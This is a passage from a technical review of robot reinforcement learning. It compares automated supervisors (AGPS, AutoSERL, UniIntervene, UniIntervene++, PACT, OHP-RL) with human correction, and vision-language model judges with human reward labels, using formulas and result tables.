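Chen and colleagues also compared the agent's boxes with the value estimates of a fully trained HIL-SERL policy. The centres of the boxes fell close to the region to which HIL-SERL's critic assigned the highest value, although the agent had no experience of the task. They conclude that foundation models have an "intrinsic value prior", meaning some information about where success is likely before any practice. A simpler explanation is that the model can locate a USB port in an image. The reward comes when the plug is in the port, so any method that locates the port will also find the area of highest value.

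The evidence that the box helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that a VLM is useful for drawing it. An engineer could measure the position of a fixed socket once and type in a box of the same size. People already give the software outer limits for the workspace, and the agent's box only tightens them. With the memory switched on, the agent may need to draw just one good box for the whole run. Training with a hand-measured box would show how much the VLM adds. The VLM should be more useful when the socket moves between attempts, or when a robot has to switch tasks without an engineer measuring each one.

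Waypoints may have helped with the USB task too, since the prompt also suggests moving towards the socket in two steps. The knot and towel results are simpler to explain, because the agent can usually do those tasks itself and its waypoints are therefore much like an operator's corrections.

Chen and colleagues also mapped the critic's values around the USB port at several stages of training to examine how the policies behave away from the ideal path. HIL-SERL had a narrow corridor of high values, while AGPS had a broad funnel. In one test, the gripper started where HIL-SERL's values were close to zero. The HIL-SERL policy froze or drifted, but the AGPS policy moved back towards the slot and succeeded.

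FLOAT argues that human operators show the robot only the most direct routes, whereas its own method lets the policy correct small misalignments itself and so practice recovering. Human correction doesn't always produce a narrow corridor, though. HIL-SERL's developers also found a funnel on their memory-card task, with human corrections, so the corridor may reflect how one operator steered.

The two explanations are also in tension, because the box is supposed to help by keeping the robot in a small area, while the funnel is supposed to help by letting it experience a wide one. Both could be true if the box applies only after a trigger, as in the pseudocode, or if the funnel fits inside the box.

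A newer model also understands tasks better than it carries them out. In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 controlled a two-armed robot on two benchmarks, RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo, using 11 low-level commands and no robot training data. It coped well with new layouts and open-ended instructions but handled contact poorly. The paper attributes fewer than half of the failed trials to the agent itself, so the overall failure rate would overstate the agent's weakness. The results still support the division of labour in AGPS, where the large model interprets the scene layout and the robot learns to handle contact by trial and error.

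### Where the guidance fails

Chen and colleagues name visual mistakes as a main limitation. The VLM can misjudge a position, particularly when something blocks the view, or report an object that isn't there. Noise in the agent's perception also explains why it sometimes failed to hang the knot.

If a waypoint is slightly wrong, the learner gets some poor experience, and its critic can learn that those movements earned no reward (though on a real robot, the arm may also hit something). But if the box leaves out the port, the policy can't succeed while that box is in use. Reusing boxes from successful attempts should reduce this risk, provided the scene hasn't changed since.

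The delay is the other main problem. The robot can pause beside a socket while it waits for the model's response, but a falling object keeps moving during the delay. Chen and colleagues therefore expect the method to be less suitable for highly dynamic tasks. FLOAT can also miss failures, and the agent can't help with those.

### What people still supplied

AGPS removed the person who corrects the arm during training, but people did a good deal of work beforehand. They recorded the demonstrations that the policy learns from and FLOAT uses for comparison. They also supplied about as many examples for the success classifier as HIL-SERL typically uses, and the cameras had to be calibrated so that image points could be converted to positions.

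The prompts contain a lot of human knowledge about the particular tasks. Besides the movement sequences in the table, they specify how tight the box should be for insertion and, for towel folding, include an instruction to draw one box around both the starting corner and the target. An earlier version of the paper, which covered only the USB and knot tasks, includes the prompt for choosing between the two kinds of help. That prompt gives "USB insertion" as an example of a task for exploration pruning and "hanging on a hook" as one for action guidance, so the agent already had the answer for both test tasks.

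This work takes much less time than watching a robot for an hour, and much of it could be reused for similar tasks. But because of it, the results are only weak evidence of how the agent would handle a task that nobody had prepared it for. People also reset the scene by hand, though Chen and colleagues suggest that AGPS could learn to do this too, for instance by unfolding the towel after each attempt.

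### Asking only when the policy is uncertain

FLOAT needs demonstrations to compare against. Another way to decide when to call the model is to measure how unsure the policy is. In 2025 Merler, Bonetta and Magnini, in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Selective Vision-Language Model Supervision*, tried this in a simple computer game, using the entropy of the policy:

H = −Σ π(a|s) · log π(a|s)

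π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in situation s. Dividing H by the logarithm of the number of actions puts it on a scale from 0, when the policy is certain, to 1, when all actions are equally likely. Take a policy with four actions and a threshold of 0.75. If it gives one action a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, its entropy is 0.68 and it acts alone. If the favourite drops to 60% and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.80 and the policy can ask for help.

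The game was FrozenLake, in which a character must cross a grid without falling into holes and is rewarded only for reaching the goal. Merler and colleagues used a single 8-by-8 map and a small VLM, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. They ignored some calls for help at random so that the learner could still explore, and cached the model's answers for reuse.

The VLM couldn't reach the goal by itself. With its guidance, the learner reached nearly perfect scores in all five training runs, while some runs without guidance stayed close to zero. Calls to the VLM stopped at about step 18,000 of a planned 500,000. Guidance added only about five minutes to a run of 85 minutes.

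*Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to seven simulated environments. Its method, SAGE, also trains the policy to imitate the VLM's suggestions. In the final tests, the policy worked on new versions of each task without help from the VLM. The table gives the average of the best scores from three runs. A perfect score is 10 in EZPoints and 1 in CardMaze, so scores are comparable only within a row.

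| Environment | Task | No guidance | VLM alone | SAGE | Steps with a VLM call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Cross a new icy grid each time | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.103 | 1.7% |
| EZPoints | Make 12 from two playing cards | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 1.2% |
| CardMaze | Match a card's suit five times in a row | 0.007 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 13.3% |
| Fetch | Pick up the named object | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.122 | 2.7% |
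| GoToDoor | Go to the right door | 0.131 | 0.127 | 0.147 | 1.5% |
| LavaGap | Get past lava to a goal | 0.945 | 0.083 | 0.688 | 2.0% |
| ALFWorld | Carry out household instructions | 0.111 | 0.108 | 0.150 | 26.9% |

CardMaze is the clearest success and resembles the USB result. The VLM never completed the task, but the policy it guided did so every time. A teacher can be right about most single steps and still fail a long task. For example, if it picked the right card 60% of the time, it would get five in a row in only 8% of attempts.

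Guidance didn't always help. In LavaGap, the learner did better without it. In Fetch, the trained policy was worse than the VLM acting alone. The gain in GoToDoor was about as large as the variation between runs. The ALFWorld test was preliminary and used a shorter training budget and a different VLM.

A model's own score was also a poor predictor of how well it taught. When Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters played EZPoints alone, it scored −3.4, well below the 0.175 of Qwen3.5, the VLM used for most of the table. Yet the policy guided by Gemma reached a perfect 10, while the one guided by Qwen stayed at 0. Bonetta and colleagues also tested a teacher that chose actions at random, to check whether any advice would help. It never improved on learning without guidance, and in LavaGap it reduced the score from 0.945 to zero. The advice has to contain something useful about the task, even if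 the model giving it can't complete the task itself.

In a much longer test of 5 million steps, a rule-based teacher that knew the right moves replaced the VLM. The guided learner reached 0.997 in FrozenLake and perfect scores in EZPoints and CardMaze, while the unguided one stayed at or close to zero in all three. For tasks like these, guidance can determine whether and how quickly the learner finds a solution.

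The learner also had to imitate the advice. When Bonetta and colleagues removed the imitation part of training, the score on CardMaze fell from 1.000 to 0.000, and even the rule-based teacher barely helped. One likely reason is that PPO, the learning algorithm, is designed to learn from actions the current policy chose. SAGE leaves the VLM's actions out of PPO's policy update, so without imitation they have little direct effect on what the policy does. AGPS doesn't have this problem because its algorithm is off-policy. Bonetta and colleagues also tried giving more weight to suggestions that turned out well, but this made no consistent difference.

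A trigger based on uncertainty misses a bad action when the policy is confident in it. FLOAT could still catch the mistake if the robot ended up somewhere unlike the demonstrations. But FLOAT may also interrupt a good new solution because it looks unfamiliar, while an entropy trigger would allow it.

It is also unclear how well the entropy trigger would work on a robot arm. All seven environments have a fixed list of actions, such as "turn left" or "choose the second card". An arm's movements are continuous, so there is no number of actions to use in scaling entropy from 0 to 1. HIL-SERL's algorithm also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied, so high entropy may reflect the training settings as much as real uncertainty. Bonetta and colleagues found in early experiments that current VLMs were poor at giving exact numerical commands, such as speeds or motor forces. They suggest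 using the models to set intermediate goals or choose skills instead, which is close to how AGPS uses its ready-made movements.

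## Can rules or learned value estimates do the correcting?

AGPS queries a very large vision-language model when an attempt goes wrong. Three other systems from 2026 correct the robot with much lighter software. AutoSERL, by Liu and colleagues, applies geometric rules to one recorded demonstration. UniIntervene, by Deng and colleagues, tracks a learned value estimate and steers the robot back when the estimate stops rising. *UniIntervene++* learns whether the policy or one of two automated helpers should control the robot.

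Liu and colleagues began by listing the situations in which HIL-SERL's operator has to take over. Sometimes the policy's movements shrink until the arm hovers around one spot. Sometimes the critic overrates the wrong movements, and the arm keeps moving away from its target. Ordinary exploration can also bring the arm up against an obstacle, and the robot can get stuck close to the target even when nothing else has gone wrong. The operator steers the arm away from obstacles partly for safety, but in the other cases mostly has to notice that the robot isn't making progress.

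### Rules based on one demonstration

AutoSERL needs two points marked on its recorded path: a safe place to retreat to, and the place where the held object makes firm contact with its target. The developers find both by replaying the recording on the robot. For a plug, the retreat point might be a few centimetres above the socket and the contact point at its rim.

During an attempt, the software tracks a "sliding window", a short stretch of the recorded path that shows roughly where the arm should be at that time. The window starts at the beginning of the path and normally moves forward by one recorded point per time step. At each step, the software finds the point in the window nearest the gripper. If that point is more than 20 millimetres away, a motion planner can move the arm towards it until the gap is less than 5 millimetres.

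Before moving the arm, the software measures the angle between the recorded path's direction near the gripper and a line from the gripper to the chosen point. If the angle is more than 90 degrees, the point is behind the robot and the software does not override the policy.

Suppose the gripper has to descend 150 millimetres in a straight line and the window is 30 millimetres long. If the gripper stops 60 millimetres down, the planner pulls the arm forward once the back of the window passes 80 millimetres, because every point in the window is then more than 20 millimetres ahead. If the gripper has instead reached 100 millimetres while the front of the window is only at 70, the policy carries on, because the nearest point is 30 millimetres behind the gripper.

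The direction check therefore lets the robot move faster than the person did. In one test on the plug task, Liu and colleagues used a deliberately imperfect demonstration of 99 steps, and the trained policy finished in 54.

A plug jammed on the rim of its socket may be only a few millimetres from its final position, so the window rule can miss it, and a recovery rule covers this case. The software finds the point on the whole recording nearest to the gripper and compares it with the point that was nearest 20 steps earlier. If the two are less than 5 millimetres apart and the robot is between the retreat and contact points, the software treats the robot as stuck. The planner then moves the arm to the retreat point and replays the recorded movement from there to the contact point.

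AutoSERL's termination rule turns off all corrections for the rest of training once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten interventions in a single attempt.

Liu and colleagues measured how much training time AutoSERL and HIL-SERL each needed to succeed in all 50 test attempts. They also gave SERL the same training time as AutoSERL. HIL-SERL and SERL each started with 20 demonstrations.

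| Task | AutoSERL (minutes) | HIL-SERL (minutes) | SERL's success in AutoSERL's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB insertion | 8 | 6 | 40% |
| Plug insertion | 8 | 8 | 0% |
| Hanging a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 | 0% |
| Hanging a correction tape | 25 | 60 | 12% |
| Hanging a spoon | 35 | 70 | 0% |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 | 0% |

AutoSERL's entire time advantage over HIL-SERL comes from the three hanging tasks, which took AutoSERL 93 minutes in total and HIL-SERL 178. The other three tasks took AutoSERL 61 minutes and HIL-SERL 59. A recorded path may be especially useful for hanging an object, because the robot has to guide a hole or curve onto a hook from the right direction. HIL-SERL's times also depend on how well its operator steered. Liu and colleagues repeated AutoSERL's training on the plug task with five random seeds, and every run ended at or near 100% success.

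Every attempt had the same start, which suits a method built around one path. Even so, after 20 demonstrations, simple imitation succeeded in only 5 of 50 attempts at USB insertion and 2 of 50 at plug insertion. A plain replay of the recording would have been a useful further comparison, because it might succeed fairly often from a fixed start.

In a separate test, the plug's starting position varied by up to 3 centimetres in each horizontal direction. The software added a planned movement to the start of the recording. AutoSERL again did better than SERL. Corrections stayed on throughout training, so this test did not cover the termination rule.

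### How incomplete or endless help can harm learning

Without the sliding window, AutoSERL needed more steps to reach 100% success on the plug and USB tasks. Removing the recovery rule but keeping the window was worse, and the robot learned less well than it did with SERL, which had no corrections. Liu and colleagues explain that the window can guide the robot into positions close to failure. It brings the plug to the socket, where jams happen, and the robot then has to escape by trial and error.

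Continuing the corrections throughout training was also harmful. On the drawer task, success peaked at about 19,500 steps and then declined. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policy came to rely on the corrections, or that the software wrongly classified small movements as being stuck and kept sending the arm back. The drawer robot can move up to 5 millimetres per step, and the recovery rule applies when its net progress over 20 steps is less than 5 millimetres, or 5% of the maximum. A policy making fine adjustments around a handle could plausibly be that slow.

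Help can also end too early. A termination threshold of 50 interventions gave worse results than the usual ten. With the higher threshold, a success with 40 interventions would be enough to end the help, even though the policy had done little of the task on its own.

The distances also needed some tuning. Liu and colleagues normally started corrections at 20 millimetres and ended them at 5. Performance on the plug task fell when they started at 5 or 40 millimetres instead, and when they ended at 1 or 20. But they used the standard settings for all six tasks, so engineers may not need to retune them for each similar task.

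### Predicting damage is a different problem

A learned model might recognise problems that distance rules miss. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict failures that a person would have to fix, such as a broken glass or a ball that has rolled out of reach.

Their method, FARL, uses a world model, a network that predicts what will happen over the next few steps if the policy continues. It adds up the predicted violations:

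C_H = Σ γ_risk^(i−t) · C(s_i, a_i)

C is 1 when a step breaks a rule, for instance by hitting a wall, and 0 otherwise. The factor γ_risk gives less weight to violations further in the future. If the total exceeds a safety limit, a recovery policy takes over. Both the world model and the recovery policy learn from recordings before training starts and then stay fixed.

On three tasks with a real robot arm, FARL reduced these failures by 73.1% compared with the same learning method without protection. A person had to spend 30 to 60 minutes per task demonstrating successes, failures and recoveries from near-failures.

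A plug resting harmlessly against a socket breaks no rule, so a system like FARL is unlikely to intervene. Deng and colleagues therefore used failure-aware learning as a baseline for UniIntervene, which looks for lack of progress. Their version replaced FARL's world model with an image classifier that took as input two frames from each of two cameras, along with recent value estimates. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed failures and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.33 for inserting a memory card and 0.25 for folding a towel. The comparison tested this weaker detector, so FARL's own world model might have done better.

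### How UniIntervene detects a stall

UniIntervene also uses a VLM, but one with 2 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the one in AGPS. Deng and colleagues trained it specifically to output numbers and movements, so nobody has to ask it questions in words.

At each step, the model receives the camera images, the task instruction and the action the policy is about to take. It predicts a compressed description of the next image and estimates a value from that prediction. Deng and colleagues argue that predicting the next image gives a steadier measure of progress, because a single current image contains little information about what an action will lead to.

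The model learns its values from another network trained on recorded successes and failures. In a successful recording of T steps, step t has a progress label of t/(T − 1), so the labels rise evenly from 0 to 1. Every step of a failed recording is labeled 0. On insertion recordings kept out of training, the average value was 0.53 for successes and 0.09 for failures. The difference was smaller for picking up an eggplant, where failures averaged 0.24.

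A low value alone isn't a good reason to intervene. Every attempt starts with a low value, and the value can dip briefly when the robot touches an object or adjusts its grip. UniIntervene instead calculates a risk from the last eight changes:

R_t = (1 − V_t) · Σ γ_r^i · (ε − ΔV_(t−i)), for i = 0 to 7

V_t is the current value and ΔV is the change from one step to the next. The expected gain per step, ε, is 0.005. The factor γ_r is 0.9, so recent changes count for more. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−R)), turns the risk R into a score between 0 and 1, and recovery starts when the score is at least 0.5.

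Here is the result for three attempts with a current value of 0.30:

| Last eight changes in value | Weighted sum | Risk | Score | Recovery starts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 0.02 every time | −0.085 | −0.060 | 0.485 | No |
| Up 0.02 seven times, then down 0.03 | −0.035 | −0.025 | 0.494 | No |
| No change | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.505 | Yes |

The brief drop doesn't trigger recovery because the robot had been making good progress, but eight steps without progress do.

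Deng and colleagues include the factor (1 − V_t) to reduce the risk near the end of a task, but with a threshold of 0.5 it can't change the decision. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a risk of zero, and multiplying the risk by a positive number doesn't change its sign. The formula therefore tests whether the weighted average gain has fallen to 0.005 per step or less. At that rate, a whole task would take 200 steps, whereas the two successful attempts that Deng and colleagues analyse took 42 and 95.

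In practice, a network estimates the risk, and Deng and colleagues also trained the trigger on past moments they labelled as declines, plateaus or sudden drops. The trigger's decisions may therefore differ from those the exact formula would give.

Other researchers have used similar tests to help policies that have finished training. The method in *Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models* (2026) keeps one count of consecutive steps with little progress and another for slower problems, such as a robot moving back and forth without getting anywhere. It also checks that the robot is in a suitable state before starting a recovery.

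### Returning to a remembered good state

After UniIntervene detects a stall, it uses a memory of pairs from earlier attempts to decide where to send the robot. Each pair contains a situation in which the robot needed help and a better one that it reached later in the same attempt. Deng and colleagues kept 120 pairs for most tasks and 240 for towel folding, chosen to cover different stages of each task.

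The software compares the current image and instruction with stored ones and picks the closest match. If a memory card is tilted against its slot, for example, the match might be an earlier attempt with a similar tilt, and the goal would be a later moment when the card was upright above the slot. A recovery policy then generates a sequence of eight movements towards the goal, because the arm is rarely in exactly the same place as before and replaying the old movement wouldn't work. The policy is trained by imitation on the recorded segments between such pairs of moments.

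Deng and colleagues compared HIL-SERL alone with versions that had automated help. Each cell shows the success rate, followed by the human intervention rate during training.

| Task | HIL-SERL | With failure-aware learning | With UniIntervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up an eggplant | 90% / 28.7% | 85% / 20.4% | 95% / 10.0% |
| Inserting a tube | 60% / 30.2% | 60% / 22.1% | 70% / 15.8% |
| Inserting a memory card | 85% / 32.3% | 75% / 27.9% | 95% / 12.1% |
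| Wiping a whiteboard | 85% / 30.5% | 80% / 21.9% | 90% / 10.9% |
| Folding a towel | 85% / 49.8% | 85% / 30.9% | 90% / 24.1% |
| Average | 81% / 34.3% | 77% / 24.6% | 88% / 14.6% |

The evidence for less human work is stronger than the evidence for better policies. The success rate rose from 81% to 88%, which is only seven more successes in 100 test attempts and could easily be chance. The human intervention rate, measured over three training runs, fell by about half or more on every task, although it still depends on when the operator chose to step in.

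Deng and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed on the eggplant and memory-card tasks. The complete system had a 95% success rate and an 11.1% human intervention rate.

| Part removed | Success | Human intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Value estimate | 85% | 18.7% |
| Trend over several steps | 85% | 16.9% |
| Memory of good states | 85% | 16.1% |
| Prediction of the next image | 90% | 15.8% |

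Removing the memory didn't change how accurately the system detected stalls (the F1 score stayed at 0.882), but success fell by ten percentage points, or four of the 40 test attempts. If that difference is real, the robot needs a useful place to continue from as well as the ability to recognise a stall.

Finding such a place may not require a learned recovery policy. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) makes the arm retrace its recent movements before returning control to the policy. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) found that a scripted retreat could reproduce the gain from a learned corrector. Both papers study policies that are no longer being trained, so they don't show which kind of recovery gives better training experience. But their results make a scripted retreat a sensible baseline for systems like UniIntervene.

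UniIntervene also depends on what it learned in advance. Deng and colleagues warn that poor value estimates could trigger recovery too early or too late, and that the memory may be less reliable for new kinds of failure. They still expect people to handle rare and unsafe cases.

### Learning when to give control back

The policy improves during training, but UniIntervene's values and recovery policy stay the same. *UniIntervene++* addresses this by training a scheduler alongside the policy. The scheduler gives control to one of three options for a limited time:

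- the learning policy;
- trajectory correction, which moves the gripper to a point on a recorded successful path;
- CodePolicy, a coded routine that plans movements and gripper commands from the estimated positions of objects.

The scheduler takes account of the current scene and the results of its recent choices. For an option that runs for k steps, its reward is:

R = Σ γ^j · r_(t+j) − c_call − c_dur · min(k/K, 1), for j = 0 to k − 1

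The sum is the ordinary task reward. A penalty of c_call applies when the scheduler calls either helper, but not when it uses the policy. The last term is a penalty that grows with how long an option runs, up to a maximum of c_dur, with K setting the time scale. The scheduler learns the value of each option by adding this reward to the discounted value of the best option available afterwards.

Suppose CodePolicy succeeds 90% of the time from a certain position and each call carries a penalty of 0.1. Ignoring discounting and the time penalty, calling it has a value of 0.8. A policy that succeeds 40% of the time has a value of 0.4, so the scheduler calls CodePolicy. When the policy's success rate reaches 85%, its value is higher than CodePolicy's and the scheduler stops calling for help.

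This works only if the scheduler's estimate for the policy rises as the policy improves. If the scheduler always chose CodePolicy, that estimate could stay at 0.4. The system therefore runs regular probes, during which the policy has to work without help for a set number of steps. A probe succeeds if the arm completes the task or makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far. The unassisted period becomes longer after several successes in a row and shorter if the arm strays too far or triggers a safety stop.

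Measuring progress along the path prevents aimless movement from counting as success, but it could penalise a good new route far from the demonstration, unless the robot finishes the task during the probe.

*UniIntervene++* compares four methods on ring transfer, tube insertion, USB insertion, whiteboard wiping and towel folding, with 60 test attempts per task.

| Method | Average success | Average human intervention rate |
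|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

UniIntervene++ reduced the human share of the help much more than the total amount of help. People and automated helpers together had control for 56.04% of its training steps, slightly more than the human share under HIL-SERL. The amount of help fell as the policy improved. On the ring task, the two helpers' share of control dropped below 10% while the policy's unassisted success rose from zero to 88.33%.

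AutoSERL's results suggest that simple path rules can be enough for insertion tasks. It needed human control for only 0.10% of steps on tube insertion and 3.91% on USB insertion, but 17.07% on the ring task and 33.55% on towel folding. In one ring attempt, the gripper closed without grasping the ring. A rule that checks only the arm's position can't detect this mistake, so AutoSERL brought the arm back to the recorded path and the robot continued towards the target with nothing in its gripper. CodePolicy could open the gripper, realign it and retry the grasp.

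Two tasks were used to test the parts of UniIntervene++:

| Version | Ring transfer | Towel folding |
|---|---|---|
| No help (SERL) | 0% | 0% |
| Without CodePolicy | 0% | 0% |
| Without trajectory correction | 50% | 47% |
| Random choice among the three options | 75% | 80% |
| Complete system | 88.33% | 85% |

CodePolicy made the largest difference. Even a scheduler that chose at random, with a 20% chance of picking CodePolicy each time, reached 75% and 80%. Learning which option to choose added about 13 points on the ring task and 5 on the towel. Every version with a scheduler kept the probes, so these tests don't show how much the probes contributed.

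CodePolicy also contains knowledge about each task that someone has to program before training, so some of the human work moves from correcting the robot to writing CodePolicy. CodePolicy's success rate on its own would show how much of each task the policy still had to learn.

### Keeping the policy from relying on help

AutoSERL permanently stops helping after one sufficiently independent success, so a policy that later gets worse receives no more corrections. UniIntervene++ can resume helping after it withdraws, but it needs repeated probes to determine whether the policy still needs help.

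Another remedy is to change what the learner takes from each correction. Luo and colleagues had already warned that long, successful rescues can inflate the critic's values. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, address this problem with a method called PACT. It estimates progress from demonstrations and looks for a stretch before the takeover in which progress fell. It then compares the critic's values for the policy's action and the human's action at the moment of takeover:

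A = max(Q(s, a_policy) − Q(s, a_human), 0)

If the critic scores the policy's action 0.80 and the human's action 0.70, A is 0.10. PACT subtracts up to that amount from the training targets for the bad stretch, subtracting the most near the end. If the critic scores the human's action higher, PACT subtracts nothing.

Across five real tasks, PACT had a success rate of 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, and a human intervention rate of 32.3%, compared with 47.1%. PACT also trains the policy to move towards the human's action and away from the rejected one, so these results reflect both changes.

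The influence of a correction can also fade as the policy catches up with the human. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a "gate" that sets how strongly the policy should follow the human in each situation. Where the human has intervened, the gate's target depends on how much better the critic rates the human's action than the policy's current one. The target is 0.65 if the critic rates the human's action 0.6 higher, and 0.5 if it rates the two equally. Where the human hasn't intervened, training pushes the gate towards zero.

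On a bell-pressing task, a constant weight of 0.5 gave 76% success, while the gate gave 100%. A gate with a fixed target of 0.5 for human corrections also reached 100%, but took 3.0 seconds per attempt instead of 2.4. Much of the benefit may therefore come from limiting the person's influence to situations where they intervened.

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) introduced SiLRI, which adjusts for operators' imperfect corrections in each situation. It reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL took.

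Mo and colleagues then tested both methods on a sandbag-moving task with less helpful corrections: the operator moved the arm away from danger but no closer to the goal. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. An automated supervisor that only retreats would give similar corrections, so a policy trained to copy them could learn to back away without learning to finish the task.

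## How do AI judges compare with people as a source of reward?

Automated corrections can show a robot how to recover, but a person or a program still has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. In AutoSERL, a person did this, while HIL-SERL and AGPS needed a classifier trained on roughly a thousand example images per task. A general AI judge would need only a written instruction, such as "pull the drawer out".

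*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared such a judge with a person as the source of reward for a real robot arm. The arm opened a drawer in 10% of trials before training, 80% after training with the AI judge's scores, and 90% after training with a person's. On another task, moving a toy monkey onto a towel, it succeeded in 50% of trials after training with the AI judge's scores and 75% with a person's.

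That judge scored one attempt at a time. Other AI judges compare two attempts and pick the better one, and a separate network learns a reward from their choices.

### Scoring a single attempt

The simplest automated score measures how well a camera image matches the written task. A model such as CLIP turns both into embeddings, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them. FLOAT uses the same measure to compare images. The score is fast to calculate but coarse. A picture of a gripper touching the handle of a closed drawer may match "open the drawer" almost as well as one of the drawer open a few centimetres. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on six simulated tasks with this kind of reward alone, and their average success rate was 8.9%.

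A larger vision-language model can score a video of the whole attempt. RoboReward's scale runs from 1 to 5 and rates only how the attempt ended. A score of 1 means nothing relevant to the task changed, 3 means the robot made good progress but missed a major requirement, 4 means it missed one minor requirement, and 5 means it met every requirement.

Lee and colleagues chose this scale after testing three kinds of prediction on three simulated tasks. They trained a VLM to predict success or failure, a continuous progress score, or a progress score with five levels. Policies trained on either progress score did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's success signal, but those trained on predicted success or failure did much worse. One likely reason is that a wrong success-or-failure prediction can give a failed attempt full reward, while a progress score that is off by one level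 still ranks most attempts correctly.

A language model can also write a program that computes the reward. Eureka and Text2Reward, both from 2023, were early examples. For a drawer task, the program might reward the gripper for getting closer to the handle and then for each centimetre the drawer moves. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* that this approach usually requires access to the simulator's code, and that checking a program can take several complete training runs. A real robot has no simulator to provide the drawer's position.

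The programs also vary in quality. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Text2Reward reached 99.5% success at closing a door, 17.0% at opening a drawer and 6.5% at a soccer task. It averaged 46.4% over six tasks.

### Comparing two attempts

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts was better than to give each one a number. The usual way to turn such choices into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. A reward network assigns a number to every step, and R_A and R_B are the totals for clips A and B. The model then gives the probability that a judge prefers A:

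P(A preferred) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

Suppose an untrained network gives clip A a total reward of 1 and clip B a total reward of 2. The formula then gives a probability of 0.27 that the judge picks A. If the judge does pick A, the training loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the rewards for the steps in A and lowering those for the steps in B. Once the total is 2 for A and 1 for B, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.

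After many comparisons, the network can score steps that no judge has seen. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use those scores to improve the policy, which then produces new clips for the judge to compare.

The formula depends only on the difference between the totals, so adding 5 to both R_A and R_B doesn't change the result. A judge can therefore rank a hundred failed attempts without the reward network learning that they all failed, so a robot that has to stop when the plug is in needs a separate test for success. Each label also applies to a whole clip, and the network has to infer from many clips which steps made one clip better than another.

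Turning a poor judge's scores into comparisons does not reliably improve results. In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used each of six versions of earlier image-scoring models both directly as a reward and to label pairs of clips. Labels worked better for four of the six. The largest gain in success rate was from 38.5% to 60.4%, but another model's rate fell from 59.4% to 51.9%.

### Preference labels from vision-language models

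RL-VLM-F (Yufei Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human labeller with a large model such as Gemini. The model received two camera images and a description of the task, analysed the images, and then chose the one closer to the goal. A reward network learned from its choices, as it would from a person's.

VLP instead trained a smaller model to compare robot videos. Its training data came from 45 tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. A scripted policy produced expert attempts and attempts that stopped halfway, and random movements produced the bad ones, so people didn't have to rank the videos within each task. The model also learned to prefer a video of the instructed task to one of a different task, and to rate two videos of the wrong task equally. It had to use the instruction to make these comparisons.

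On five tasks outside the training set, VLP's preferences matched labels computed from the simulator's true reward 97.4% of the time. However, the three grades of attempt in its data differ widely in quality, and two near-misses would probably be harder to rank.

Policies trained on VLP's labels did slightly better than policies trained on the simulator's. Average success rates were 71.0% against 62.9% with one learning method, 57.5% against 55.2% with a second, and 83.8% against 78.0% with a third. Liu and colleagues suggest that the simulator's reward doesn't always represent the goal well. But each task had only 100 labels. On the button-pressing task, the two sets differed on about seven labels, yet success with the first method rose from 72.6% with the simulator's labels to 90.1% with VLP's. With so few comparisons, changing a handful of labels may be enough to change the result.

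PLARE, a method developed by Luu and colleagues, used Gemini without special training to label which of two clips was preferable, based on the first, middle and last frame of each. PLARE has no reward network, so it uses these labels to adjust the policy directly, making the movements in the preferred clip more probable than those in the other. Luu and colleagues also gave Gemini's labels to RL-VLM-F, and trained another policy on perfect labels from the simulator.

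| Simulated task | Gemini's labels that were correct | Success, RL-VLM-F | Success, PLARE | Success, perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 70% | 67.4% | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 69% | 65.1% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| Sliding a plate | 81% | 49.0% | 58.7% | 57.0% |
| Opening a safe door | 70% | 65.2% | 70.9% | 85.0% |
| Average | 73% | 61.7% | 70.0% | 78.3% |

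Wrong labels hurt performance much more on some tasks than on others. About 70% of Gemini's labels were correct on three of the tasks, but policies trained on them scored below those trained on perfect labels by 2 percentage points for the drawer, 14 for the door and 18.5 for the puck. Gemini's labels were most accurate on plate sliding, but even perfect labels gave only 57% there, so something other than label errors was limiting the policy.

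PLARE and RL-VLM-F had the same labels, so PLARE's advantage comes from how it uses them. That advantage may be slightly overstated, because Luu and colleagues reported PLARE's best training setting for each task, and because RL-VLM-F was designed for robots that keep collecting new experience, while both methods here learned from a fixed set of recordings. About half of those recordings were successes, and simply copying all of them gave 51.9%.

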